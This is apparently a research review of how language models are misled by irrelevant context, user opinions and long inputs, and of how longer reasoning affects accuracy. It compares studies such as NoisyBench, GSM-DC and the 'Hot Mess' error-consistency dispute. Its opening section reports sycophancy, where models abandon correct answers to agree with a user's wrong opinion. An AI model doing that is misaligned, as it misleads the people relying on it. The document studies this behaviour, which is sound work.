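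Smaller models can also abandon answers they know. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave up 32.8% of its correct MMLU answers when a user stated a wrong opinion. The test included only questions the model had answered correctly both before and after the researchers swapped the options. However, a model can answer correctly both times without favoring the correct answer by a large margin in log-odds.

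Evidence on whether sycophancy falls with capability is mixed. *Check My Work?* (2025), which simulated students asking about their homework, found that more capable models were less prone to adopting a suggested answer, though most models changed their answers on as many as 10–20% of questions. It attributes this difference to better models recognising implausible suggestions more easily. If so, their advantage should shrink on hard questions, where wrong suggestions are less obviously wrong. Earlier work by Perez and colleagues, which *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews, found that larger models were more sycophantic.

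### Difficulty, uncertainty and correctness

These experiments often conflate difficulty, uncertainty and correctness. Difficulty is a property of the task, and researchers can estimate it from how often models or people answer correctly. Uncertainty describes one model on one question and depends on how the model divides probability among the possible answers. Correctness is whether the model's most probable answer is right. Models are usually less certain and more often wrong on hard questions, but not always.

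The table shows how far GPT-4o's accuracy without a document diverged in *ClashEval* from the average probability it assigned to its own answers.

| Questions | Clean accuracy (%) | Average probability of its answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News | 8.8 | 46.9 |
| Names | 44.5 | 84.7 |
| Dates | 54.0 | 77.3 |
| Locations | 57.5 | 87.7 |
| Drug doses | 57.8 | 81.8 |
| Sports records | 62.8 | 49.8 |

GPT-4o was most accurate on sports records, but it was about as unsure of those answers as of its answers about news stories it could hardly have known. It was less accurate on names but much more confident. Its lower accuracy on names suggests that a false document would mislead it more easily about names than about sports records, but its higher confidence suggests the opposite. The confidence comparison is imperfect because it uses probabilities averaged over tokens, and race times and people's names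 consist of different kinds of tokens.

The five-model study by Jeripity Venkata describes page views as a measure of certainty, but they show how often a model probably saw a subject in training, which is closer to difficulty. The study also compared right and wrong first answers, using a version in which one message reminded the model of its answer and then contradicted it with a false statement. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement in 83% of cases when its first answer was wrong and 57% when it was right. For the other four models the difference was under 5 points and not statistically reliable, but three of them followed the statement more than 93% of the time either way, which left little room for a difference. The main analysis did not control for correctness, so part of the effect of fame may come from models being right more often about famous subjects.

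Confidence is also difficult to measure without affecting it. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that stated lower confidence at the start were easier to persuade. But asking models to state their confidence made their answers less robust on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Token probabilities and repeated runs avoid this problem, but many commercial models do not provide probabilities, and running each question hundreds of times is expensive.

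An experiment could separate the three by taking questions that models in general find equally hard, measuring one model's probabilities on each, and comparing its right and wrong answers at the same level of confidence. Without such a comparison, it is hard to predict what a capability gain will do. Training that adds knowledge should make a model more confident and more often right. Hints would also have less influence on a model trained only to be more confident, but its answers would be no better.

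### What a confidently wrong model does

A confidently wrong model can look robust. Owusu and Feldman's result implies that it may ignore an irrelevant number as well as a model that knows the answer does, so its anchoring index would be close to zero. Misleading hints would not lower its accuracy much either, because its accuracy is already low. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 4% and a wrong one 95%, a misleading hint can lower its accuracy by at most 4 points.

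A correct hint can help an unsure model more than a confidently wrong one, even if it shifts the odds equally in both. In Guo and colleagues' study, a dog's opinion multiplied the odds of the named answer by about 11 in one model. The same shift would raise the probability of a correct answer from 40% to 88% in an unsure model, but only from 4% to 31% in a confidently wrong one, which would usually still give its wrong answer.

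Such models may be common. Without a document, Llama 3 answered 23% of the *ClashEval* questions correctly but gave its answers an average probability of 73%. Even so, when the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, Llama 3 adopted the document's answer in 79% of cases and GPT-4o in 90%.

Relying more on its own confidence would help a model resist false documents, but it would also make the model keep more of its wrong answers. Wu and colleagues tested a rule that chose between GPT-4o's answers with and without a document, keeping the one whose probability ranked higher relative to the model's usual confidence in that situation. Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, and the rate at which false documents misled the model fell from 30.4% to 10.7%. But the rate at which it kept a wrong answer despite a correct document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

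Challenging a model without offering another answer is even less useful against confident errors. *Not One Belief* found that such challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not fix wrong ones, and asking the question again did not fix them either. For short factual answers, nearly all of the persuasive effect came from the specific answer a user supplied. Someone who questions every answer without knowing the right one is therefore likely to lose some correct answers and fix almost no wrong ones.

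## What longer reasoning does to distraction and to the consistency of errors

The reasoning models that Young tested with hints differed in size and training, so their results can't isolate the effect of reasoning itself. To measure that effect, researchers have to keep the model fixed and vary how long it reasons. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to notice that a sentence is irrelevant and to find a use for it.

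### Questions whose answer is always two

Gema and colleagues wrote 5,000 counting questions whose correct answer is always 2. A typical prompt starts with "You have an apple and an orange" and ends with a question about how many fruits you have. Between the two are one to five distractors. In half of the questions, the distractors are mathematical statements, for example about probabilities. In the other half, they are snippets of Python code that suggest another way of counting.

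The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they told the model how much to reason. They did this with a token budget and keywords ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", or, for OpenAI's models, with the low, medium and high settings. In the natural setup, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, ranked them by reasoning length and compared accuracy across the ranks.

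With mathematical distractors, the models were almost always right when they reasoned little or not at all. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% in both setups. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much more, but only in the natural setup, where with five distractors it was right on 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, perhaps partly because it reasoned more briefly.

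With code snippets as the distractor, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% when it was told to reason at length, R1's hardly changed, and o3's started lower but improved with more reasoning. A model's resistance to one kind of distractor was therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to the other, even on the same counting task.

### Why an easy task can be unsafe

Opus 4's accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points when it reasoned, although it was nearly certain to answer correctly when it replied at once. The ceiling effect suggests that a model should lose little on tasks this easy. If its accuracy fell from 99% to 87%, the log-odds of a correct answer fell by about 2.7, which is more than the average shift that a dog's opinion caused in Qwen. R1's drop from 70% to 30% is a log-odds shift of only 1.7, so Opus 4's loss may be larger than R1's even though it is smaller in percentage points.

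The initial certainty seems to offer little protection because a reasoning model works out the answer again from the material in the prompt instead of simply defending its first answer. The researchers read the reasoning and found that models often started with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then returned to the details. The models also tried to use every piece of information they had, which helps in most school problems, where every number matters, but is harmful when some details are irrelevant.

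The distractors made a trivial task look hard, and the models responded by reasoning for longer. Measuring difficulty on the task without distractors, for example by accuracy or the number of steps, would not have revealed this.

All 5,000 questions contained at least one distractor, so the experiment can't show how longer reasoning would affect answers to the bare question about the apple and the orange. The prompts are also artificial. Someone who mentions probabilities and then writes "calculate" seems to want a calculation, although 2 is still the only correct answer. The researchers found no such decline on ordinary school arithmetic, including GSM-IC. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

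### Familiar puzzles

In a variant of the test, Gema and colleagues made trivial questions resemble famous paradoxes. One states the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday problem, but then asks how many rooms there are, and the answer is 1. Opus 4 and R1 did worse when told to reason for longer. In their reasoning, they often named the paradox first and then applied its complicated solution.

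Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. The researchers suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the models dealt with the simple question instead. The harm from irrelevant text therefore seems to depend less on its amount than on whether it suggests a wrong method.

McKenzie and colleagues traced some failures of larger models to an easier task within the intended one, whereas in the paradox questions the models replaced an easy task with a harder one. The two problems also seem to have different causes, because longer reasoning hardly reduced reasoning models' performance on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse.

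### Predicting grades and solving puzzles

In a test with realistic data, models predicted students' grades from 0 to 10 based on their study hours, sleep, stress and other habits. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours. As it reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate.

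A teacher might also expect sleep and stress to affect grades, so they are not obviously irrelevant. The models had to guess how much each habit mattered, and longer reasoning gave them time to come up with plausible explanations for why the weaker habits would matter. Not all models got worse, and most showed no clear trend when they chose their own reasoning length.

Adding examples to the prompt largely solved the problem. When the researchers included eight or sixteen other students with their grades, every model's predictions improved. With sixteen examples, Opus 4 kept relying on study hours however long it reasoned. On GSM-NoOp, eight worked solutions had not helped several models ignore a misleading clause. The grade examples may have worked better because they contained evidence about which information mattered, whereas the worked solutions left out the misleading clause.

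Long reasoning can also fail without irrelevant information, as logic puzzles show. In these puzzles, a model uses a list of clues to work out, for example, which position a designer occupies in a row of people. The grids ranged from 5×5 to 8×8. In the natural setup, longer attempts were less accurate. In the shortest attempts, models tended to work through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried many possible arrangements and repeatedly doubted conclusions they had already reached. R1 got worse with longer reasoning at every grid size, including 8×8, the only size without distracting clues.

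### Harm without longer reasoning

Distractors can also reduce accuracy without lengthening the reasoning. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that reason about images, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding irrelevant objects to photographs and irrelevant figures to geometry diagrams led the models to make more mistakes, but they did not reason for noticeably longer. Irrelevant sentences in the question did lengthen the reasoning, and they reproduced the decline that Gema and colleagues had found.

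In the photographs, the content of the reasoning was more informative than its length. Models mentioned about as many visual features as before, but a larger share of them belonged to the added objects, and accuracy fell as this share rose. Limiting the length of the reasoning would therefore not be enough to prevent distraction, but telling the models to focus on the main object helped.

### Questions that nobody can answer

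Long reasoning can lead a model away from a correct answer even when the prompt contains no distractor. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, gave seven models 31 questions designed to have no determinable answer, such as whether physicists will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035, and 14 controls, which were simple multiplications and probability problems. For the undetermined questions, only "cannot be determined" counted as correct. Each model answered every question five times under each of five instructions, which ranged from answering directly to reasoning for about fifteen steps or without a limit.

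| Instruction | Correct on undetermined questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1 |
| Up to three steps | 66.5 |
| About seven steps | 64.7 |
| About fifteen steps | 64.4 |
| No limit | 62.1 |

The instruction to reason lowered accuracy by an average of 12.7 points on undetermined questions and 1.7 points on the controls. The estimated loss on undetermined questions was 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5) in a statistical model that accounts for differences between models and questions. Most of the loss came with the first few steps of reasoning.

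The effect varied widely between models. It was clear in all three Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar tendency, but neither result was conclusive, and the smallest model, phi3.5, recognised undetermined questions more often when it reasoned. When Bogdan allowed the effect to vary between questions as well, the probability that reasoning does more harm on undetermined questions dropped to 93.5%, just short of the study's 95% threshold. None of the seven models was a specialised reasoning model.

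The scoring is also open to doubt. Twenty of the 31 undetermined questions were long-range forecasts, and answering "no" after reasoning about a fifth force is arguably a sensible prediction. A model with no room to reason might also pick "cannot be determined" as a safe default, without having identified the question as undetermined. The results show that reasoning makes models more willing to commit to an answer, but whether that is a mistake depends on the question.

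Bogdan's data also help interpret other experiments that use the natural setup. When Bogdan analysed the number of steps models actually wrote instead of the number they were told to write, the result reversed, and longer reasoning appeared to help on undetermined questions. Models choose how much to write as they go, so a long answer may reflect careful work or difficulty with the question. When Bogdan used only the differences in length caused by the instructions, longer reasoning again looked harmful. R1's fall from 70% to 30% may therefore exaggerate the effect of length, since R1 could have written some of its longest answers because it was already having difficulty. The decline in Opus 4 is stronger evidence because it also appeared when the researchers set the budget.

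### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that makes the same mistake every time from one that makes it only occasionally. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by asking models the same questions at least 30 times. They split the error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

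error-incoherence = total variance / total error,

where both totals run over all questions. A value of 0 means that the model always makes the same mistakes, and a value of 1 means that its errors are entirely inconsistent.

One version of the split uses squared differences. Each answer is scored as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for every other, so a correct answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2. The table applies this to a made-up question where the model only ever chooses A, which is correct, or B, which is wrong.

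| Answers A / B | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

The first and last rows have the same variance, but it makes up a small part of the first row's large error and most of the last row's small error. With only two possible answers, this version of error-incoherence equals accuracy. Hägele and colleagues mainly used another version, based on logarithms, and found similar patterns with both.

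Models' errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning. This held for GPQA, programming tasks, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations. Since harder questions also take more reasoning, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar.

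Imposing longer reasoning through larger budgets again gave a different result, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study model size, Hägele and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy rose fastest with size on the hardest questions.

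Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones, so it made up a larger share of the errors that remained.

That pattern resembles the idea that capability gains might reduce distraction only on easy tasks. However, the pattern is about a share of the errors, and this share can rise even when a model becomes more consistent.

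### A dispute about the measure

RobertM (2026) argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's use of "incoherence" was misleading. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent, even though it would hardly ever make an error. RobertM also considered the evidence on model size mixed at best. In Gemma 3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

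Two of the researchers replied in the comments on RobertM's post. One agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and preferred "cross-sample error-consistency". The other apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, saying that error-incoherence had a complex relationship with model size but an "extremely robust" one with task length. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

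The second researcher also pointed out that two of the paper's three main comparisons showed a clear rise in error-incoherence with intelligence. These two are weak evidence about distraction. One is a survey in which a few people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. The other used small networks, with at most 5 million parameters, trained to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding a minimum. Only the third comparison, which used Qwen3 models, measured language models answering questions.

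Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, identified a more serious problem. In the logarithmic version, if a model's most common answer to a question is correct, practically all of its error on that question counts as variance. They demonstrated this with made-up answers for two hypothetical models, each of which departed from its usual answer once in nine attempts. The model that gave the right answer eight times and a wrong one once scored 1.000, the maximum, while the model that gave the right answer once and the same wrong one eight times scored 0.125.

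Over a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers one question correctly in seven of ten attempts and gives the same wrong answer to another all ten times. Three of its answers differ from its most common answer and thirteen are wrong, so its error-incoherence is 23%. A larger model gets the first question right nine times and the second all ten times. Its one wrong answer is also the only one that differs from its most common answer, so its error-incoherence is 100%.

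Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures: the spread of a model's answers, how often two attempts disagreed, how often an attempt differed from the most common answer, and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, so the larger models were more consistent on hard questions too. The same was true on GPQA.

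Both findings can be true, because the larger models gave more consistent answers overall, but a larger share of their remaining errors may have been occasional lapses on questions they usually got right. For someone who relies on a model, the lower rate of lapses matters more than the share of errors that are lapses. I don't count the Qwen3 result as evidence that hard tasks make larger models less stable.

 

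The flaw in the measure is a weaker explanation for the result on reasoning length. Accuracy was lower on the questions that took the most reasoning, and lower accuracy tends to reduce error-incoherence, yet error-incoherence rose. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for the gap between shorter and longer attempts, which is that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The slight improvement with larger budgets fits this explanation, since it gives no sign that extra reasoning in itself makes errors less consistent.

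### What inconsistent errors reveal about distraction

Hägele and colleagues varied the context, though they did not add distractors. Before each MMLU or GPQA question, they placed randomly drawn example questions, using ten different sets of examples and three attempts with each. Like distractors, the examples have no bearing on the correct answer, but they also show the model what kind of answer to give. If a model changes its answer because it saw different examples, the change counts as variance, along with ordinary randomness between attempts.

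Graham and colleagues separated these two sources in a smaller experiment. They asked 20 factual questions in three framings, one of which added that the user hoped the answer was yes, and collected 20 answers to each version. Where answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was between attempts with the same framing. The leading models hardly varied, so the result mainly applies to models that researchers had deliberately trained on narrow and often harmful data. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the example questions contributed to the variance in Qwen3.

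A distractor that stays in the prompt for every attempt can instead lower error-incoherence. The model in the middle row of the table is split evenly between A and B. A misleading hint that multiplied the odds of B by nine would move it to the top row. Its error would rise from 1.0 to 1.8, but its error-incoherence would fall from 50% to 10%, because it would make the same mistake nearly every time. A highly distractible model could therefore look consistent, so error-incoherence can't replace a comparison of the same task with and without the distractor.

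The consistency of errors also determines whether repeated attempts help. Majority voting recovered much of the accuracy that Codex had lost on GSM-IC, so many of its errors there must have been inconsistent. Voting is less likely to help when a distractor leads most attempts to the same wrong answer. If R1 gets a counting question right in only 30% of its longest attempts, the correct answer can still win the vote, but only if the wrong answers are spread over several other numbers.

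## Noisy documents and chat histories on demanding benchmarks

Many of the distractors described so far were a sentence or two long, and many of the tasks were easy. People who use a model for demanding work often give it much more irrelevant material, such as search results, files and the rest of a long conversation. Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench to recreate these conditions. On its reasoning tests, a strong model sometimes lost less accuracy than a weak one and sometimes much more.

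### How NoisyBench adds noise

The eleven datasets include three sets of questions about retrieved documents, three hard reasoning tests and two sets of customer-service tasks in which the model uses tools. The other three test alignment, including BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Lee and colleagues gave seven reasoning models 2,766 questions in each of the four conditions. Most distractors were over 12,000 tokens long.

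The document questions came with their own hard negatives. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote those for the reasoning and alignment tests, with instructions to imitate the question's details and typical mistakes without changing the answer. A language model also checked the results, and the researchers discarded only 2.7% of the questions. The audit in the GSM-NoOp replication rejected a far larger share, so some of NoisyBench's hard negatives may be more relevant than intended.

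### Two models on three hard tests

The table compares Gemini-2.5-Pro with Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with only 4 billion parameters, on three tests. AIME25 contains problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, BBEH-Mini contains difficult logic puzzles, and GPQA contains science questions.

| Test and model | Clean score (%) | Random document (%) | Hard negative (%) | Change in log-odds, random document | Change in log-odds, hard negative |
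|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 | −0.49 | −0.36 |
| AIME25, Qwen3-4B | 82.7 | 60.0 | 59.3 | −1.16 | −1.19 |
| BBEH-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 70.2 | 66.3 | 35.2 | −0.18 | −1.47 |
| BBEH-Mini, Qwen3-4B | 33.5 | 25.0 | 23.4 | −0.41 | −0.50 |
| GPQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 | −0.74 | −0.85 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-4B | 66.7 | 39.9 | 60.7 | −1.10 | −0.26 |

With hard negatives, Gemini lost 4.5 points on AIME25 and Qwen3-4B lost 23.4, but on BBEH-Mini Gemini lost 35.0 points and Qwen3-4B only 10.1. The reversal also appears in log-odds, so it isn't explained by Qwen3-4B having fewer points to lose on BBEH-Mini. Gemini's log-odds shift was less than a third of Qwen3-4B's on AIME25 and almost three times as large on BBEH-Mini.

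The results depended on the kind of distractor as well as the test. Measured in log-odds, random documents affected Gemini less than Qwen3-4B on all three tests, but hard negatives, which are written to look useful, affected Gemini more on two of them. Greater capability may help a model ignore text on an unrelated subject without helping it ignore text that looks useful.

The tasks also differ in where the necessary information comes from. A competition problem is short, and a model can solve it using mathematics it already knows. Its hard negative is much shorter than those in the other tests and only discusses concepts that the problem mentions. In the logic puzzles, the model has to find the information it needs in the prompt, next to a long document that looks similar. NoisyBench varies the task and the distractor's length and content together, so the table can't show which of them caused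 the reversal. A separate analysis suggests that content matters more than length, because accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question, but longer distractors did not lead to longer answers.

Gemini might also be unusually easy to mislead with text that it wrote itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because its score also fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG, one of the document tests with ready-made hard negatives. Accuracy without distractors can be a poor predictor of accuracy with them. On the same test, Gemini-2.5-Flash and gpt-oss-120b both scored 77.0% without distractors, but hard negatives reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's score to 31.0% and gpt-oss-120b's only to 72.4%.

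### How far the scores can be trusted

AIME25 has only 30 problems, so Gemini's loss amounts to one or two problems, which could easily be chance, and Qwen3-4B's to seven. Other models' results also don't fit the idea that capability protects against distraction on this test. DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than Qwen3-4B, fell from 76.0% to 41.4%. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored only 56.0% on the clean problems, well below the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Lee and colleagues also report two very different AIME25 scores for what they describe as the same Qwen3-4B model with hard negatives, 59.3% in the main results and 14.4% in their training experiments.

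The scoring is also hard to interpret. For tests that normally report accuracy, the researchers say they counted a question as solved if the model got it right at least once in several attempts, usually eight. Under that rule, random guessing would score about 90% on GPQA's four-option questions, yet the weakest model scored 30.0% on the clean version. Either that model often failed to give a usable answer or the table uses a different rule.

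The BBEH-Mini result is less subject to chance because it is based on several hundred puzzles. Among the six models other than Gemini-2.5-Pro, capability made little difference to how strongly the distractors affected them. Their clean scores ranged from 17.2% to 55.3%, but their log-odds shifts with hard negatives were all between −0.50 and −0.86.

Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Distractors generally reduced performance less in larger models, but most of the improvement had appeared by 8 billion parameters, and the two largest models performed almost identically.

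### The headline drop of 80%

The paper's summary reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. The figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven models, whose average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single score near zero can dominate it. The DeepSeek model scored 0.8% on the retail customer-service tasks. Without that dataset, its harmonic mean fell by 51%, and its ordinary average over all eleven datasets fell by 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the reported drop of 38% becomes 29% with an ordinary average.

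The paper's text also says that random distractors reduced Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on BBQ from 94.0% to 60.5%. According to its own table, hard negatives caused that drop, while random documents lowered the score to 90.0% and random chats to 84.0%. A random chat did have a large effect on one other alignment test, which asks about a model's wish to survive, lowering Gemini's score from 84.4% to 53.7%.

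### Agents with tools and longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues found that giving models retrievers and calculators raised their scores on clean tasks but lowered them in all three noisy conditions. They suggest that models with tools trust whatever the tools return, carry early mistakes into later steps, and search again using terms from the distractor. They did not test these explanations separately.

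Agents may also have trouble deciding which tools are relevant. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.5 found 90% of the tools it needed, but only 20% of the tools it selected were relevant. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) altered different stages of tool use in more than 15,000 test cases. Agents that usually succeeded on the clean tasks failed much more often on the altered ones, especially when the alteration changed what a tool returned. Some of those changes may have removed or falsified necessary information, so distraction may not explain all the failures.

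Longer reasoning did not solve the problem in NoisyBench either. Lee and colleagues let the models decide how long to reason, as Gema and colleagues did in their natural setup. On clean tasks, longer answers were more accurate in some datasets and less accurate in others, but with hard negatives they were less accurate in every dataset and model the researchers examined. As in other experiments with this setup, some answers may have been longer because the questions were harder.

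### Long inputs on simple tasks

Even simple tasks become harder when the relevant information is buried in a long input. In July 2025, Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, published *Context Rot* by Hong, Troynikov and Huber. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked 18 models a question about that sentence. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The hidden sentence gave the answer, which was to write every week. Some versions of the text also contained similar sentences, such as advice from a professor to write every day.

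A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The loss grew as the input became longer, even though the question stayed the same. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often responded that they could not find an answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one. An accuracy score counts both as errors, but a user can notice a missing answer more easily than a wrong one.

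Hong and colleagues also asked models 306 questions about earlier chats, giving them either only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens long, or the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning improved results on both versions but did not close the gap. With the full history, a model must find the relevant parts as well as ignore the rest, so the gap measures more than distraction.

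Chroma has a commercial interest in the conclusion that developers should select what they put into a prompt. It published its code and data, so others can check the results. The models it tested are now more than a year old.

### Smaller losses in newer models

None of the newer experiments repeats NoisyBench on the strongest current models, but several use similar distractors. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu et al., 2026) tested models on 270 questions about long documents, adding either four documents on a similar topic or four random ones of similar length.

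| Model | Source document only (%) | With four random documents (%) | With four hard negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

These losses are far smaller than Gemini-2.5-Pro's 51 points on MultihopRAG. Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant documents, but the test also differs, since its hard negatives are real documents that share a topic and the document with the answer is always included. Documents on similar topics did clearly more harm than random ones only for GPT-5-mini, after the researchers combined the results for two and four documents.

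Average accuracy can also stay almost the same while accuracy on individual questions changes a lot. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before questions from four demanding tests. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than one point on each test. But on the tenth of questions where the words did most harm, its accuracy fell by up to 12 points after a correction for chance variation. Improvements on other questions cancelled out these losses. GPT-5.4's average on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by only 2.1 points, but the corresponding fall on the worst-affected tenth was 26 points. Web pages and chat histories caused similar changes.

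A model's results tended to change more on questions where it was unsure, though the correlation was modest (0.21). This also held in log-odds, so the ceiling effect doesn't fully explain it. This is some reason to expect results on hard questions to be less stable than a constant shift would predict, although they can change in either direction. A little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, but raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the losses on the worst-affected questions.

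### A passage in an economics exam

Newer models can still lose many points to a short distractor. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average. Models that reason by default fell from 66.5% to 55.1%, and those with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3% to 30.4%. These drops are similar in log-odds (−0.48 and −0.60), so the reasoning models were more accurate but not clearly less distractible. Qwen3.7 Max was the most accurate model and among the least affected, but other reasoning models were among the most affected.

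The passage did more harm on problems a model had rated as easy. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the easiest quarter and 6.1 on the hardest. This is partly a floor effect, because models never solved 42% of the hardest group even without the passage. When Akimitsu left out the problems that each model solved less than half the time, the relationship between difficulty and harm was no longer statistically reliable.

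Akimitsu has not published the problems, to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't easily check whether every passage is truly irrelevant.

### Near-perfect scores and longer searches

Some newer models lose almost nothing on logic problems, though this may partly be a ceiling effect. *QMFOL* (2026) tested models on 576 problems per condition. Adding twenty distractors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 99.65% to 98.78% (two errors to seven) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 85.94% to 76.56% (81 errors to 135). The log-odds of a correct answer fell more for Gemini (1.26) than for Claude (0.63), but Gemini's figure is very uncertain because it made only two errors without distractors. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) kept the necessary reasoning at four steps and added up to 128 irrelevant rules. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model still solved every problem, while a 14-billion-parameter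 version of DeepSeek-R1 solved only 65% with 64 irrelevant rules.

Accuracy can depend much more on the number of steps in a task than on the kind of irrelevant text around it. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) asked models whether a chain of citations connects two scientific papers. They filled the rest of the input with computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages or other citation networks. The kind of filler made no consistent difference to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or a Qwen3.5 model. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered at least 83% of questions correctly on chains of up to 16 papers, but only 59% on chains of 32. Every question contained filler, so the experiment can't show how much the filler reduced accuracy.

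The models did respond differently when Tran and Saparov added the option "None of these targets is reachable from the source" to multiple-choice questions that always had a correct answer among the other options. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14% and the Qwen3.5 model's from 72% to 15%, both below the 20% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. The two weaker models also wrote about half as much as before, which suggests that they chose the new option instead of continuing to search.

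## Whether training against distractors carries over to harder tasks

Developers can try to teach a model to ignore distractors by including them in its training tasks. For this to help with demanding work, the skill has to carry over to tasks unlike those in training. It might carry over to tasks with more distractors, to new kinds of distractor or to harder tasks, but one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

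### Longer problems in GSM-DC

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, to imitate worked solutions to 30,000 GSM-DC problems. The solutions use only the necessary quantities, so the model learns to leave out the distractors. The researchers report that when a model was trained on problems with 2 to 7 steps, its performance fell sharply on longer ones, which had up to 22. However, the chart they cite shows a model trained on up to 15 steps, so the evidence for a sharp fall is much stronger for training on up to 15 steps than for training on up to 7.

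The main experiments used training problems with up to 15 steps and varied the number of distractors. The table shows step accuracy, which requires every step of a solution to be correct.

| Distractors in training | 2–15 steps, clean (%) | 2–15 steps, distracted (%) | 16–22 steps, clean (%) | 16–22 steps, distracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
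| Medium number | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |

On problems of up to 15 steps, training with many distractors reduced the accuracy drop caused by distractors from 46 points to 4. On longer problems, it raised accuracy with distractors only from 13.2% to 18.6%, and about half of that gain also appeared on problems without distractors. Training with few distractors led to worse results on long problems than training with none, even when the test contained no distractors. The cause is unclear.

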